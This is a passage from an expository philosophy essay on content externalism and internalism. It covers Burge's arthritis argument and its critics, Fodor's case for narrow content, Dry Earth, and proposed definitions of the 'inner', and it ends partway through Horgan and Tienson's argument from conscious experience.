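In a 1977 paper, McGinn told Putnam that he only had to extend his views about the world's contribution to meaning to mental states (quoted in Wagner 2020, *Mind Ain't in the Head*). Burge agreed with the criticism but thought that McGinn had proved too little. In *Other Bodies* he gave the example of Alfred, who believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside had been in its place, Alfred's belief would have been false, but his mind would have been no different, since he would have been applying the same thought to another apple. Burge took McGinn to have shown only that Oscar's beliefs are about one liquid and Twin Oscar's about another, which an internalist can accept as easily as the story about the apples.

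Burge's own argument depends on how the word "water" works in a belief report. Oscar can hope that there is some water within twenty miles without hoping that there is some H₂O within twenty miles, since he may never have heard of H₂O. The word "water" therefore does more than identify the liquid his hope is about. It also conveys how he thinks of that liquid, and how a person thinks of things is surely part of his mind. So if "water" is the wrong word to use in reporting Twin Oscar's hope, the two men differ in their thinking.

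He gave two reasons why "water" is the wrong word for describing Twin Oscar's thoughts. First, Twin Oscar has never come across water or met anyone who has, and nobody on his planet uses a word that translates ours, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. Second, if his thoughts were about water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, such as his belief that there is water in the next town. There is no reason to call his beliefs false and Oscar's true when both men formed them in the same way and the beliefs serve them equally well.

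Burge added a case in which Oscar's and Twin Oscar's beliefs differ in truth. Someone tells each of them, "Water lacks oxygen," and each believes it. Oscar's belief is false, but Twin Oscar's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen. An internalist can reply that a thought containing "I" can also be true for one man and false for the other, even though they think of themselves in the same way. The example therefore counts against internalism only if "water" does not work like "I", as Burge had argued on other grounds.

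### A patient with a pain in his thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) developed his most famous argument for content externalism in three stages, none of which needs a second planet or a strange liquid.

A man has many correct beliefs about arthritis: that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which the man could have learned from any dictionary. The man is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

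Second, we imagine that the same man had lived in a different community. He has the same physical history from birth, the same diseases, pains and mental images, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. He picked up the word "arthritis" from conversation or casual reading, and nobody encouraged or discouraged him from applying it to a thigh. The only difference is that doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed laypeople in this community also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatic ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh.

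Third, Burge concludes that in the second situation the man has no beliefs about arthritis. He does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, that he has had arthritis for years or that his father had it. In that community, the word "arthritis" has a different definition and extension from ours, he knows no other word that means arthritis, and it is hard to see how else he could have acquired the notion. Later writers call the ailment he has in mind "tharthritis". When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a true belief about tharthritis, whereas in the first situation he expressed a false belief about arthritis.

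After the man speaks to the doctor, his life goes differently in the two situations, since only one of the doctors corrects him. Burge noted that the argument doesn't depend on this difference. If the man had died as soon as he had spoken, his belief would still have been false in one situation and true in the other.

### Contracts and sofas

The argument does not depend on the word "arthritis". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Burge thought that he could have used the name of an artifact, a color, a social role or a historical style, or even a verb. In one of his further cases, a client wrongly believes that an agreement has to be in writing to be a contract. The client's double lives in a community that uses the word "contract" only for written agreements. By Burge's reasoning, the client has a false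 belief about contracts, while the double has a true belief about something else.

Cases like this matter because contracts have no hidden structure, so they avoid the doubts about what "water" covered in 1750 and what counts as the same substance. Law and custom determine what makes something a contract, and if Burge is right, they also help determine the content of thoughts had by people who know them only imperfectly. Externalism would then cover much of ordinary thinking, not only thoughts about substances and species.

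Burge's example of someone who develops the theory that sofas are religious artifacts is less convincing than his example of the client who thinks a spoken promise cannot be a contract. In *Semantic Externalism and Psychological Externalism*, Wikforss points out that such a case must meet two conditions. The person must be ignorant of something central, without which nothing could be a sofa, and we must still be willing to say that the person has thoughts about sofas. How sofas are made is not central in this way, since most of us don't know it and still understand the word. Someone who denies that sofas are furniture is ignorant of something central, but for that reason we may doubt that he means *sofa* by the word. The client's case fits both conditions better. Whether a spoken promise can be a contract is central to what contracts are, and a client who gets this wrong can still worry about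 the contract he signed last week.

Burge later gave a more general reason for extending externalism to words like "mud", "bread" and "knife". We explain these words by pointing to examples, and there is always more to the examples than we know. He thought that we could not be right or wrong about an independent world unless the things in it helped determine the content of our thoughts. Wikforss accepts that objectivity requires the possibility of error but denies that it requires an imperfect grasp of one's own concepts. Someone can be wrong about whether the object in a dark room is a sofa and still know exactly what a sofa is. Michael McKinsey denied that the arthritis case shows that the meanings of all general terms depend on a speaker's surroundings.

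### What Burge's experts do

Putnam's assayer has to examine a ring to find out whether it is gold, and she may get it wrong. Burge's doctor can say without examining the patient's leg that the problem in the thigh is not arthritis, because he knows what the word covers. In Burge's example, the practice of doctors and dictionary writers helps determine what "arthritis" covers, much as lawmakers and judges decide what "fruit" covers for the purposes of a tariff.

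Burge's social argument therefore does not support Putnam's verdict about 1750, when neither planet had experts on its liquid. Wikforss notes that if only the practice of the best-informed speakers mattered, "water" would have had the same meaning on both planets then. Burge did think that the physical environment matters, but he left the 1750 version out of *Other Bodies* because he considered it harder to interpret and unnecessary for his purpose. In his version, scientists on each planet know their liquid's composition, but Oscar and Twin Oscar do not.

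Wikforss also concludes that Burge's social argument breaks with tradition less than Putnam's does. Burge's argument is compatible with the idea that a word's meaning comes entirely from what speakers, taken together, know and do. But it gives up the traditional account of understanding, since the patient can have a concept without knowing the conditions under which it applies. Putnam had said something similar about words, whereas Burge's patient is ignorant of the content of his own thoughts.

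### Does the patient have a different concept?

In 1991 Tim Crane objected that the patient never had the concept of arthritis. The man's dispositions are exactly the same in both situations, so, Crane argued, his concepts are the same too, and in both he has the concept of tharthritis. In our community he mistakenly expresses it with the word "arthritis", which means something else here. On this view, he is wrong about what the word means, but his belief about his thigh is true, and he has the same beliefs in both situations.

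This objection targets line 2 of the argument from words to thoughts. A person who misunderstands a word can be sincere and still not believe what his sentence means. Kent Bach supported the objection by pointing to the patient's odd conclusions. If someone infers that a pain in his thigh may be arthritis, that is evidence that he has some other notion in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gabriel Segal among the other philosophers who raise similar objections.

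Burge accepted that line 2 has exceptions. If someone who thinks an orangutan is a kind of fruit drink says that he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast, we take him to be thinking of a drink and using the wrong word, not to believe that he has been drinking apes. But Burge maintained that the patient is different, and that a great many people are like the patient. Burge's argument requires only some cases in which a person partly misunderstands a word and we still use that word, with its usual meaning, to report what the person believes.

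Burge's first reply to the objection is that we do describe the patient's belief this way. The doctor would tell a colleague that the patient thought he had arthritis in his thigh, and nobody would find the report misleading. If we applied Crane's view consistently, we would also have to say that the patient and his doctor do not disagree when they discuss the thigh, and that they never share a belief about the arthritis in his wrists. Burge's second reply appeals to how the patient responds to correction. If he had been thinking of tharthritis all along, he could have answered, "Then I used the wrong word, but I have what I thought I had." Instead he accepts that he was wrong about his thigh. Burge argued that the patient uses the word as a member of the community and so takes on responsibility for its conventions.

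The second reply is weaker than it seems. As Wikforss notes, people generally accept correction in cases like this. The man who talks about drinking orangutans would also accept it, yet we do not say that he believed he was drinking apes. So a readiness to accept correction cannot distinguish the patient from him. Burge also conceded that someone who incompletely understands a concept has "some other content that more or less captures his understanding." An internalist can ask why this other content is not enough, since it is the same in both communities and already explains why the patient thought that the pain in his thigh might be the same ailment.

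Burge can answer that a person may have both beliefs, the one about arthritis and the one with the other content. The belief about arthritis explains why the patient was mistaken, and the other content explains why he made the mistake. Burge still has to say why our ordinary reports describe what is in the patient's mind rather than what is convenient for us to say. When a child who thinks that a fortnight is ten days promises to be back in a fortnight, we can say that she believes she will be back in a fortnight or that she believes she will be back in ten days, depending on our purpose. Ordinary practice supports Burge's verdict on the patient, but for some purposes it may also support Crane's.

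Wikforss's objection differs from Crane's, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups them together. She finds it natural to say that the patient has the concept of arthritis, since he otherwise uses the word so well. She thinks he may understand the concept completely and have made an ordinary mistake about the disease, as he would if he thought that damp weather caused it. Burge's argument requires the patient's understanding to be incomplete, because the community's use is supposed to supply the part of the content that he does not grasp.

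The more clearly a mistake concerns the meaning of a word, as with the orangutans, the more inclined we are to say that the person had something else in mind. But as a mistake becomes more clearly factual, we have less reason to say that he has failed to grasp a concept. Burge's argument therefore needs at least one case in between. I think the client's mistake about the contract is one, because lawyers would call it a misunderstanding of what a contract is, and nobody would deny that he has thoughts about contracts. But it is hard to prove that a given mistake belongs in the middle.

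### Different contents and missing concepts

In the third stage, Burge claims that the patient's beliefs have different contents in the two communities and that in one of them he lacks the concept of arthritis. In *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, Derek Ball warns against turning the second claim into a general rule. Many content externalists have also accepted what Ball calls *concept-possession externalism*, the view that nobody can have a concept such as *water* without having had a certain kind of contact with water.

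No story about Twin Earth can establish the stronger view. The original story shows at most that Twin Oscar, as Putnam and Burge describe him, lacks the concept of water, not that nobody on his planet could have acquired it. Similarly, Burge assumed only that the patient's double in the other community had not learned about arthritis. The double could still learn about it from a specialist who distinguishes inflamed joints from other ailments.

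Ball and others test the stronger view with a planet called Dry Earth, where hydrogen and oxygen are so rare and scattered that they never combine. The inhabitants share an illusion that a clear liquid fills their rivers and comes out of their taps, and their chemists conclude that it is H₂O. Burge thought that these people have the concept of water, although none of them has ever encountered any. On his view, their theories and the way they talk are enough to distinguish their concept from the concept of twater.

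Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye proposed a weaker requirement, that a person must have had contact either with the kind itself or with the kinds that make it up. The inhabitants of Dry Earth meet this requirement, since they have come across hydrogen and oxygen. Ball replies that the weaker requirement no longer explains why Twin Oscar lacks the concept of water. Putnam does not say that Twin Earth has no hydrogen or oxygen, so Twin Oscar may meet the requirement too.

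Ball's main argument comes from Kripke's account of how words acquire their reference. Kripke allowed that a speaker can introduce a word for a kind with a description as well as by pointing to a sample. We can use a description to refer to something we have had no contact with, such as the first baby who will be born next century. If a word for a kind can start in this way, the chain of speakers who pass it on need not lead back to a sample. Burge himself denied the concept of water only to someone who knows no chemistry and has neither water around him nor a community that talks about it, because nothing would make his thoughts about water rather than twater.

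### Is the mind in the head?

Externalists can hold that thoughts are in the head, although Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head suggests otherwise. Davidson explains why by comparing thoughts to sunburn. Two patches of red skin may match cell for cell although only one is sunburn, because only one was caused by the sun. Similarly, two brain states may match exactly although only one is a belief about water, because the two people have had different surroundings. Both states would still be in the head.

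The comparison with sunburn shows how externalism could be true but does not prove it. Beliefs might instead be like blisters, which are blisters whatever caused them. Burge and Crane disagree about which comparison is right. McGinn has also come to think the slogan too crude. In a later essay, *Externalism Re-Formulated*, McGinn imagines a person whose brain is in his chest and by itself determines everything he thinks. His thoughts would not be in his head, but that would not make externalism true.

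Putnam acknowledged the problem in his introduction to *The Twin Earth Chronicles* (1996), a collection of essays about his argument. He recalled that in 1975 he had not known whether to conclude that the meanings of words are not in the mind or that the mind itself is not in the head. He associated the second view with the pragmatists John Dewey and William James. On that view, we should think of the mind as "a system of environment-involving capacities and interactions". He wrote that he had "equivocated" by saying that meanings are not in the head while also allowing a narrow sense of "mental state" in which our mental states are entirely in our heads. Burge and the philosopher John McDowell later convinced him that this conceded too much to the picture of the mind as a private theater.

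In *Putnam on Mind and Meaning* (1992), John McDowell argued that knowing what a word means is a mental ability, so meanings are in the mind if anything is. If Putnam has shown that meanings are not in the head, then the mind is not in the head either. Putnam's two assumptions, that knowing a meaning is a psychological state and that meaning determines extension, conflict only if psychological states have to be narrow, so we can keep both by dropping that restriction.

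Burge said the same about the two assumptions, and Wikforss objects that Burge used "determine" in two senses. If psychological states have wide content, two people in the same psychological state will mean the same thing by their words. But the state does not explain why their words have that meaning, because the surroundings that help give the words their meaning also help give the state its content. Wikforss is right, and her point shows that the assumptions survive in a form that the philosophers Putnam was attacking would not have recognized.

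McDowell denied that the mind is an organ of any kind, physical or immaterial, so he was not claiming that it is an object located outside the skull. He also rejected a reading that he attributed to McGinn, on which a thought about water is a state in the head that we describe by its relation to water. That reading fits the sunburn comparison closely. McDowell disliked it because it leaves a core of the mind that a natural science could study without considering the outside world. But this is a reason only for someone who already thinks that no such science is possible, and an externalist can accept either reading.

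Button's review of *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity* reports that by 1981 Putnam held that people with identical brains need not share the same thoughts. Wagner dates Putnam's acceptance of externalism about the mind as a whole to around 1990. These dates conflict less than they seem to, since Putnam's 1981 book still used a notion of "bracketed" belief, which sets aside whatever the belief is about. Wagner adds that Putnam accepted McDowell's conclusion without adopting the Fregean account of thought on which McDowell based it.

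Putnam's externalism never covered everything mental. In his last years he held that *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience such as the way red looks or water tastes, are entirely inside us and may be features of brain states. On this view, Oscar and Twin Oscar can have exactly the same sensations as they drink, although Oscar believes that he is drinking water and Twin Oscar does not.

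## The case for internalism

By the 1990s Putnam agreed with Burge that Oscar and Twin Oscar have different thoughts. Many philosophers have resisted this conclusion. Some reject Putnam's and Burge's claims about their examples. Others accept those claims but argue that the two men's thoughts must also share some content, because the men reason and behave in the same way.

### Three positions and two surveys

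Philosophers call content *wide* if it can differ between duplicates and *narrow* if duplicates must share it. *Extreme externalists* hold that all or nearly all content is wide, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Burge, Robert Stalnaker and Robert A. Wilson among them. *Extreme internalists*, such as Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal, hold that all content is narrow. They deny that the stories about water and arthritis show otherwise, and they think the arthritis patient has a different concept from his doctor's.

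*Moderate internalists* hold that thoughts have both wide and narrow content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jerry Fodor, Brian Loar and David Chalmers as examples. On their view, Oscar's belief that water is wet has a wide content that Twin Oscar's belief lacks and a narrow content that the two beliefs share. Moderate internalists therefore need a theory of what the shared content is. Extreme internalists do not need one, because they think the ordinary content of a belief is already narrow.

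The middle view could equally be called moderate externalism, since an externalist need only hold that some content is wide. This makes it harder to interpret the 2009 and 2020 surveys in which PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, asked professional philosophers whether they accepted or leaned toward internalism or externalism about mental content.

| Survey | Externalism | Internalism | Other answers |
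|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, 931 philosophers at 99 departments | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| 2020, philosophers at 100 comparable departments | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| 2020, all 1,514 who answered the question | 54% | 22% | 24% |

PhilPapers compares the two years by counting only people who endorsed a single position, and on that measure opinion hardly changed. The last row has fewer "other" answers because it leaves out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports 58 percent for externalism and 26 percent for internalism in 2020 when people who endorsed both count toward each. So about four percent endorsed both, and some moderate internalists may have chosen a single answer.

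### What makes Oscar walk to the well

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor accepted Putnam's verdicts about Twin Earth but argued that psychology needs a kind of content that duplicates share:

1. People's beliefs and desires cause their behavior because of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic properties, which are the properties it has regardless of its surroundings.
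3. So duplicates have the same causal powers.
4. Duplicates can differ in wide content.
5. So wide content is not what gives beliefs and desires their power to cause behavior.
6. So beliefs and desires must also have narrow content, and this is what causes behavior.

The first premise is common sense. Oscar walks to the well because he wants water and believes the well has some. If he had believed it was dry, he would have stayed at home.

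The second premise is more controversial. One reason for accepting it is that causes act locally. A lake can affect what Oscar does only by affecting his eyes, nerves and brain, and given the state of those, the lake makes no further difference to how his legs move. Another reason is that we compare people's abilities by imagining them in the same place. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight that most people on Earth cannot, but this does not make her stronger than they are. Similarly, Oscar gets H₂O when he lowers his bucket and Twin Oscar gets XYZ, but on Twin Earth Oscar would get XYZ too.

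Burge replied that causes can act locally even if we classify them by their relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mosquito bite. A bump on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, yet the bite causes the swelling. The example shows that a causal explanation can include a thing's history, but Fodor can answer that the history adds nothing to the effect. If a needle had left the skin in exactly the same state, the swelling would have been the same.

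Burge had a better reply to the comparison of abilities. He argued that we usually identify a thing's causal powers by what it does in its normal environment. If an organ were just like a heart except that its function was to pump waste, a surgeon might be able to replace a heart with it, but a biologist would still have good reason to treat the two as different kinds of organ. Psychologists might likewise classify states of mind by the things that people normally deal with.

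Burge argued that some psychologists already do this. His example was the British neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system gets from an image on the retina to information about the objects in view. Burge thought the theory assigns content to the stages of this process partly according to what normally causes them in the outside world. Segal and the philosopher Frances Egan rejected this interpretation, so the theory is not a clear counterexample to Fodor's premise.

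Other externalists have looked for facts that only wide content can explain. Fred Dretske suggested that when Oscar's desire for water makes him raise a glass, the wide content of the desire helps explain how that brain state came to control the movement. Timothy Williamson argued that wide content is useful for explaining what people will do later, since this depends on how they interact with their surroundings. If the nearest wells are dry and Oscar sets off across the hills, knowing that he wants water helps us predict what he will bring home.

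In 1991 Fodor gave up the claim that only intrinsic properties affect causal powers. Being a planet is not intrinsic, since a planet has to orbit a star, but it affects what a body can do. Belonging to a universe in which a certain coin lands heads is not intrinsic either, but it doesn't affect a body's powers. Fodor therefore needed a rule for which relational properties are causally relevant. Roughly, he proposed that a relational property is causally irrelevant to any effect with which it has a logical connection. Oscar's desire for water leads him to try to get water, and Twin Oscar's desire for twater leads him to try to get twater. This follows from how we have described their desires, so Fodor concluded that the difference between the desires does not *cause* the difference in behavior.

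This is a good answer to the claim that the two men behave differently simply because one drinks H₂O and the other drinks XYZ. It is less clear whether it answers Williamson, because Oscar's desire for water does not logically imply that he will find any.

A few years later, in *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor stopped claiming that psychology needs narrow content. He had come to think that cases like Twin Earth are either impossible under the actual laws of nature or too rare to matter to psychological laws. Other philosophers, including Gaukroger in 2017, continued to defend the causal argument.

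The step from 5 to 6 is also open to doubt. The two men share whatever makes their legs move, but that might be a brain state rather than a content. Fodor relied on his first premise to rule this out. An externalist can agree that Oscar goes to the well because of what he believes, but deny that the content of the belief has to explain each muscle movement.

### Words for things that do not exist

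Segal argued against externalism using words for kinds that do not exist. In the eighteenth century many chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. There is no such substance, so no sample of it could have helped fix the word's meaning. Yet the chemists clearly had thoughts about phlogiston, and we need to mention those thoughts to explain what they did. For example, they planned experiments based on the belief that a candle goes out in a closed jar because the air can hold no more phlogiston.

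Segal then extended the point to words like "water". The chemists would have reasoned and acted in the same way if phlogiston had existed, and people would still have held witch trials if witches had been real. People's inferences and actions depend on what they think exists, so Segal suggested that the existence and nature of a kind are also irrelevant to explaining them when the kind is real. If so, the content that explains why Oscar goes to the well is narrow.

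The first half of the argument refutes the view that nobody can have a concept of a kind without contact with it. The extension to water is weaker, because different words may get their content in different ways. Chemists could introduce "phlogiston" by describing it as whatever burning things give off, whereas people learned "water" from samples. An externalist who claims only that some content depends on surroundings can accept that the content of "phlogiston" does not.

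The meaning of a word can depend on what other people know even if the thing it names does not exist. Suppose a duke has heard chemists mention both phlogiston and caloric, the fluid they believed caused heat. All he knows about either is that it has something to do with fire. His duplicate lives in a country where the two words are switched. When the duke says "Phlogiston is real", he agrees with people who believe that burning things give off a substance. When his duplicate says it, he agrees with people who believe in a fluid that causes heat. The two men differ in much the same way as the two speakers who say "elm", although neither phlogiston nor caloric exists. Segal's argument is therefore more effective against Putnam's claims about samples than against his claims about the community.

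### Dry Earth

In 1997 Paul Boghossian applied the same idea to the word "water", using Dry Earth, a planet whose people are our duplicates but where the clear liquid in the rivers and taps is an illusion. Burge credited such people with our concept of water because their chemists had a theory of H₂O. To test externalism about Oscar in 1750, we should therefore suppose that the people of Dry Earth know no chemistry.

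Boghossian asked the externalist what concept, if any, the people of Dry Earth express with their word "water". It is hard to believe that they express none, since they seem to make plans about water, ask one another for it and argue about whose well has more. The other answer is that they express a descriptive concept, such as *the clear, tasteless liquid that fills the lakes*. But externalists usually think that our own concept of water is simple, meaning that it is not built up from other concepts. The people of Dry Earth have exactly the same inner lives as we do and use the word in the same reasoning, so whether a person's concept is simple would depend on whether the lakes are real, which Boghossian considered absurd. An internalist can avoid the problem by saying that the concept is the same on Earth, Twin Earth and Dry Earth.

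The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists replies by Daniel Korman (2006) and James Pryor (2007), both defending externalism. Korman argued that either answer is compatible with externalism. Pryor took up the question in a paper on McKinsey's argument about self-knowledge, which was also Boghossian's main concern.

The descriptive answer seems better, and it fits Putnam's account of samples, on which appearance decides what a word applies to when the samples share no hidden structure. Dry Earth has no samples at all, so it is natural to say that the word applies to whatever looks and tastes right. If the surroundings help determine the content of a person's word, they may also help determine whether that content is simple. Boghossian's objection will therefore mainly persuade people who already think that a concept's structure depends only on the thinker.

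The answer that the people of Dry Earth express no concept is much harder to defend. Gareth Evans accepted something similar for thoughts such as "this is my cat", holding that a person under the illusion of seeing a cat has only a "mock thought". But his claim applies to single mistakes, whereas this answer applies to everything a whole population has ever thought about its rivers.

### Chomsky on words and reference

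The American linguist Noam Chomsky is also an internalist, but he argues that people use words to refer to things and that the words themselves do not refer. So he doesn't claim that a speaker's inner states settle what her words refer to.

Chomsky developed this view in "Language and Nature" (1995) and *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000). He thinks a science of language should study a person's *I-language* ("I" for internal and individual), the system in the mind and brain that connects sounds with meanings. He does not think such a science could study English as a language shared by a whole community. The meanings in a person's I-language give her ways of thinking and talking about the world, but what she refers to on a given occasion also depends on her purposes and the situation.

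One of Chomsky's examples is "London". We can say that London is polluted, that it voted for a new mayor, and that it could be destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. We are talking first about air, then people, then something that could survive the loss of all its buildings, and Chomsky doubts that any single thing in the world fits all three descriptions.

Chomsky also points out that if someone dips a tea bag into a cup of water, the cup then contains tea. But if the water company purified its reservoir with tea leaves, he thinks we would still call the liquid from the tap "water", even if a chemist could not distinguish it from the tea in the cup. So our use of "water" depends on where a liquid came from and what it is for, as well as on its composition. Putnam could partly agree, since he held that what counts as the same liquid depends on our interests, but the example makes it harder to believe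 that chemists can discover the extension of the everyday word.

If Chomsky is right, linguists do not need a relation between the word "water" and a set of liquids. Putnam relies on such a relation when he claims that Oscar's word is true of H₂O and Twin Oscar's is true of XYZ. Chomsky points out that "extension" and "reference", as philosophers use them, are technical terms, so he doubts that ordinary speakers have intuitions about what these terms apply to.

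An externalist can restate the argument in terms of speakers rather than words, and say that Oscar refers to H₂O when he uses the word "water" and Twin Oscar refers to XYZ. Chomsky need not deny this, since he never claimed that what a person refers to depends only on what is in the person's head. He holds that a general theory of how people refer would have to cover too much about them and their circumstances to be a science. The disagreement is then mostly about what a theory of language should explain. A theory without reference may be enough to explain grammar and much of how words combine. But it would not let a translator determine which of the two Greek words for trees means "elm", and it would not explain why Putnam would have said something false if he had called a beech an elm.

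### Where the inside ends

Internalists and externalists need to agree on what counts as inner, and Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, tests several definitions and rejects them all. One difficulty is that there are internalists and externalists on both sides of the dispute about whether the mind is physical:

| | Internalists | Externalists |
|---|---|---|
| Dualists | Descartes, Chalmers | Burge, perhaps Davidson |
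| Materialists | Fodor, Frank Jackson, Segal | Putnam, Dretske, Michael Tye |

Farkas objected that if inner states are physical states inside the skin, Descartes cannot be an internalist. Suppose instead that a state is external only if it depends on *physical* things outside the body. Then someone who thinks that having thoughts about arthritis depends on what the experts understand, and that their understanding is not physical, counts as an internalist.

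We could leave out the word "physical" and say that whatever is inside the skin is inner. Farkas's meningitis example is a problem for this proposal, because the bacteria that distinguish Oscar's disease from Twin Oscar's are inside their bodies. Gertler strengthens the example by supposing that each kind of bacterium first appeared in the man himself, so the two men's surroundings are exactly alike. An externalist would still say that the men have thoughts about different diseases, although nothing outside the skin differs.

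Someone might reply that the only important question is whether people who are identical molecule for molecule can have different thoughts. Farkas compares this to insisting that Oscar and Twin Oscar also wear identical neckties. If they did, the argument would show that thoughts depend on more than bodies and neckties, but nobody would conclude that the mind's boundary includes the necktie.

She proposes that inner facts are those that affect how things appear to the person. Internalism is then the view that facts affect the content of a thought only by affecting how things appear to the thinker. An externalist holds that two people can think different things even if everything seems the same to both. This definition correctly makes Descartes an internalist, and it applies in the same way to the water and meningitis stories. It also explains why many philosophers have thought that externalism,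 but not internalism, makes it hard to see how we know our own thoughts. If inner facts were instead those inside the skin, both views should face that difficulty, because people have no special knowledge of their brains either.

Gertler gives three reasons why Farkas's definition doesn't match the existing debate. First, most externalists believe that their view is compatible with special knowledge of our own thoughts, which the definition rules out from the start. Second, some externalists, including Dretske and Tye, hold that a person's surroundings help to determine even what experiences feel like, and this view is contradictory under the definition. Third, Burge claimed that wide content captures how the world seems to the thinker, but anything that captures this is likely to count as inner on Farkas's definition. Farkas accepts that her definition makes externalism a view about our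 access to our thoughts. She says readers may keep the old definition if they don't then expect externalism to create a special problem about self-knowledge.

Gertler also considers a more neutral definition, on which a property is intrinsic to a thinker if having it does not require the existence of any concrete thing wholly distinct from that thinker. This gives the expected answers, but only because we assume that we already know where a thinker ends. Some philosophers think that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, and the definition does not settle whether they are right.

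She gives examples of better-defined questions philosophers could ask instead. Do a person's thoughts depend only on the physical states inside her skin? Can two people differ in their thoughts just because the experts around them have different concepts? Can a person always tell two of her own thoughts apart? Or they could first work out a theory of where a thinker ends and then return to the original question.

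Her advice is sound, because the arguments for internalism do not all support the same view. Fodor's causal argument applies to physical duplicates, not to people who are alike only in how things seem to them. Even if the two men in the meningitis story feel exactly the same, they have different causal powers, since a drug that kills one kind of bacterium might cure Oscar and leave Twin Oscar ill. Segal's point about phlogiston and witches concerns what people take to exist, which is closer to Farkas's idea of the inner. The choice of definition does not affect Putnam's example of elms and beeches, because his duplicates match in their bodies and in how things seem to them, and the trees and the foresters are outside the speaker on any of these definitions.

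## Theories of a content that duplicates share

Fodor wanted to explain behavior with narrow content, the content that Oscar's and Twin Oscar's beliefs are supposed to share. A puzzle Kripke published in 1979 gives another reason to want such content, because the puzzle concerns whether a person is being rational.

### Pierre's two beliefs about London

Pierre grows up in France, where he hears about London and comes to believe what he expresses by saying "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London and learns English from the people around him, without translating. He finds the city ugly and comes to believe what he expresses by saying "London is not pretty". He never realizes that both names refer to the same city.

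If the content of a belief consists only of a city and a property ascribed to it, then Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. Yet he is perfectly rational, and he could not discover the contradiction just by thinking. Kripke offered no solution. A natural suggestion is that the wide contents of Pierre's beliefs contradict each other but the narrow contents do not, and that whether someone is reasoning well depends on narrow content.

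The puzzle about Pierre shows that wide content leaves something out, but not that the missing part is narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker agreed that we need to distinguish the world as Pierre takes it to be from the content of our own sentences about London. But he thought that how Pierre takes the world to be depends on his surroundings as much as the content of our sentences does. A theory of narrow content therefore has to give Oscar and Twin Oscar the same content and give Pierre two contents that can both be true.

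### Descriptions and inferences

The simplest theory is that narrow content is a description. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, he thinks that the clear, odorless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here is wet. Twin Oscar thinks the same, but "around here" makes the description pick out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Pierre can likewise have one description of a city he heard about as a child and another of the city where he lives.

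The difficulty is that the words in the description may themselves be wide. A duplicate of Oscar could live in a community where "liquid" refers to very finely ground solids. We could replace "liquid" with a further description, but its words may also be wide, and it is not clear that we would ever reach words that all duplicates must use with the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests treating narrowness as a matter of degree. The belief that the liquid called "water" is wet is narrower than the belief that water is wet, because we have to imagine stranger surroundings to find a duplicate who lacks it. This notion is useful, just as "flat" is useful although nothing is perfectly flat, but it does not provide a content that every duplicate shares.

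In 1986 the American philosopher Ned Block proposed looking at how a person uses a concept instead of how the person would describe its object. The *conceptual role* of a mental symbol is the part it plays in reasoning and decision. If a person who believes both P and Q tends to believe P\*Q, and a person who believes P\*Q tends to believe both P and Q, then \* plausibly means "and". Oscar infers from "This glass contains water" that the contents will quench his thirst, and Twin Oscar makes the parallel inference, so their concepts have the same role.

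A few rules of inference are enough to give the meaning of "and", but no similar list exists for "water". If every inference counts, then Oscar's concept of water changes when he learns that water expands as it freezes, because he now draws new inferences. Nearly every difference in belief becomes a difference in meaning, and we can no longer say that two people disagree about water rather than mean different things by the word. Block recognized this problem and also asked, "is narrow content really content?" A pattern of inferences does not specify how the world would have to be for a thought to be true.

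### Fodor's function

Fodor, developing an idea of Stephen White's, defined narrow content as a function that takes a person's surroundings and returns a wide content. For the thought that Oscar and Twin Oscar express by saying "Water is wet", the function returns the content that water is wet if the thinker acquired the concept on Earth, and the content that twater is wet if he acquired it on Twin Earth. The thinker's current location matters less, so if Oscar woke up on Twin Earth tomorrow, he would still be thinking about water and would mistake XYZ for it.

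Fodor saw that nobody can put such a content into words, because English sentences have wide contents. Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich proposed a bracket notation in which "[water is wet]" stands for whatever is shared by everyone who believes that water is wet and all their duplicates. But this gives the same narrow content to everyone with the same wide belief, including Oscar and an expert chemist, who think of water very differently.

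A more serious difficulty is that the function seems to have no truth conditions. Suppose Lake Superior were full of XYZ. Then Twin Oscar would be right to think "Lake Superior is full of water" and Oscar would be wrong, although the function is the same for both. Stalnaker's *diagonal proposition* seems to help. It is true in a possible set of surroundings if the thought would be true there had it arisen there, so it gives a condition that the world can meet or fail to meet.

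Block and Stalnaker (1999) objected that we first have to say what counts as the same thought in different surroundings. If having the same mental symbols is enough, there are surroundings in which Oscar's symbols for "water is wet" mean that dogs have fur, and his belief would count as true there because dogs have fur. If the thought must also have the same wide content, Twin Oscar's surroundings are excluded, because his thought has a different wide content. If it must have the same narrow content, the definition of narrow content is circular.

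### Content from conscious experience

In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that conscious experience gives us a content that duplicates share:

1. Much of what our mental states represent depends only on what it is like to be in them.
2. What it is like to be in a state depends only on what is inside the person.
3. So much of what our mental states represent depends only on what is inside the person.

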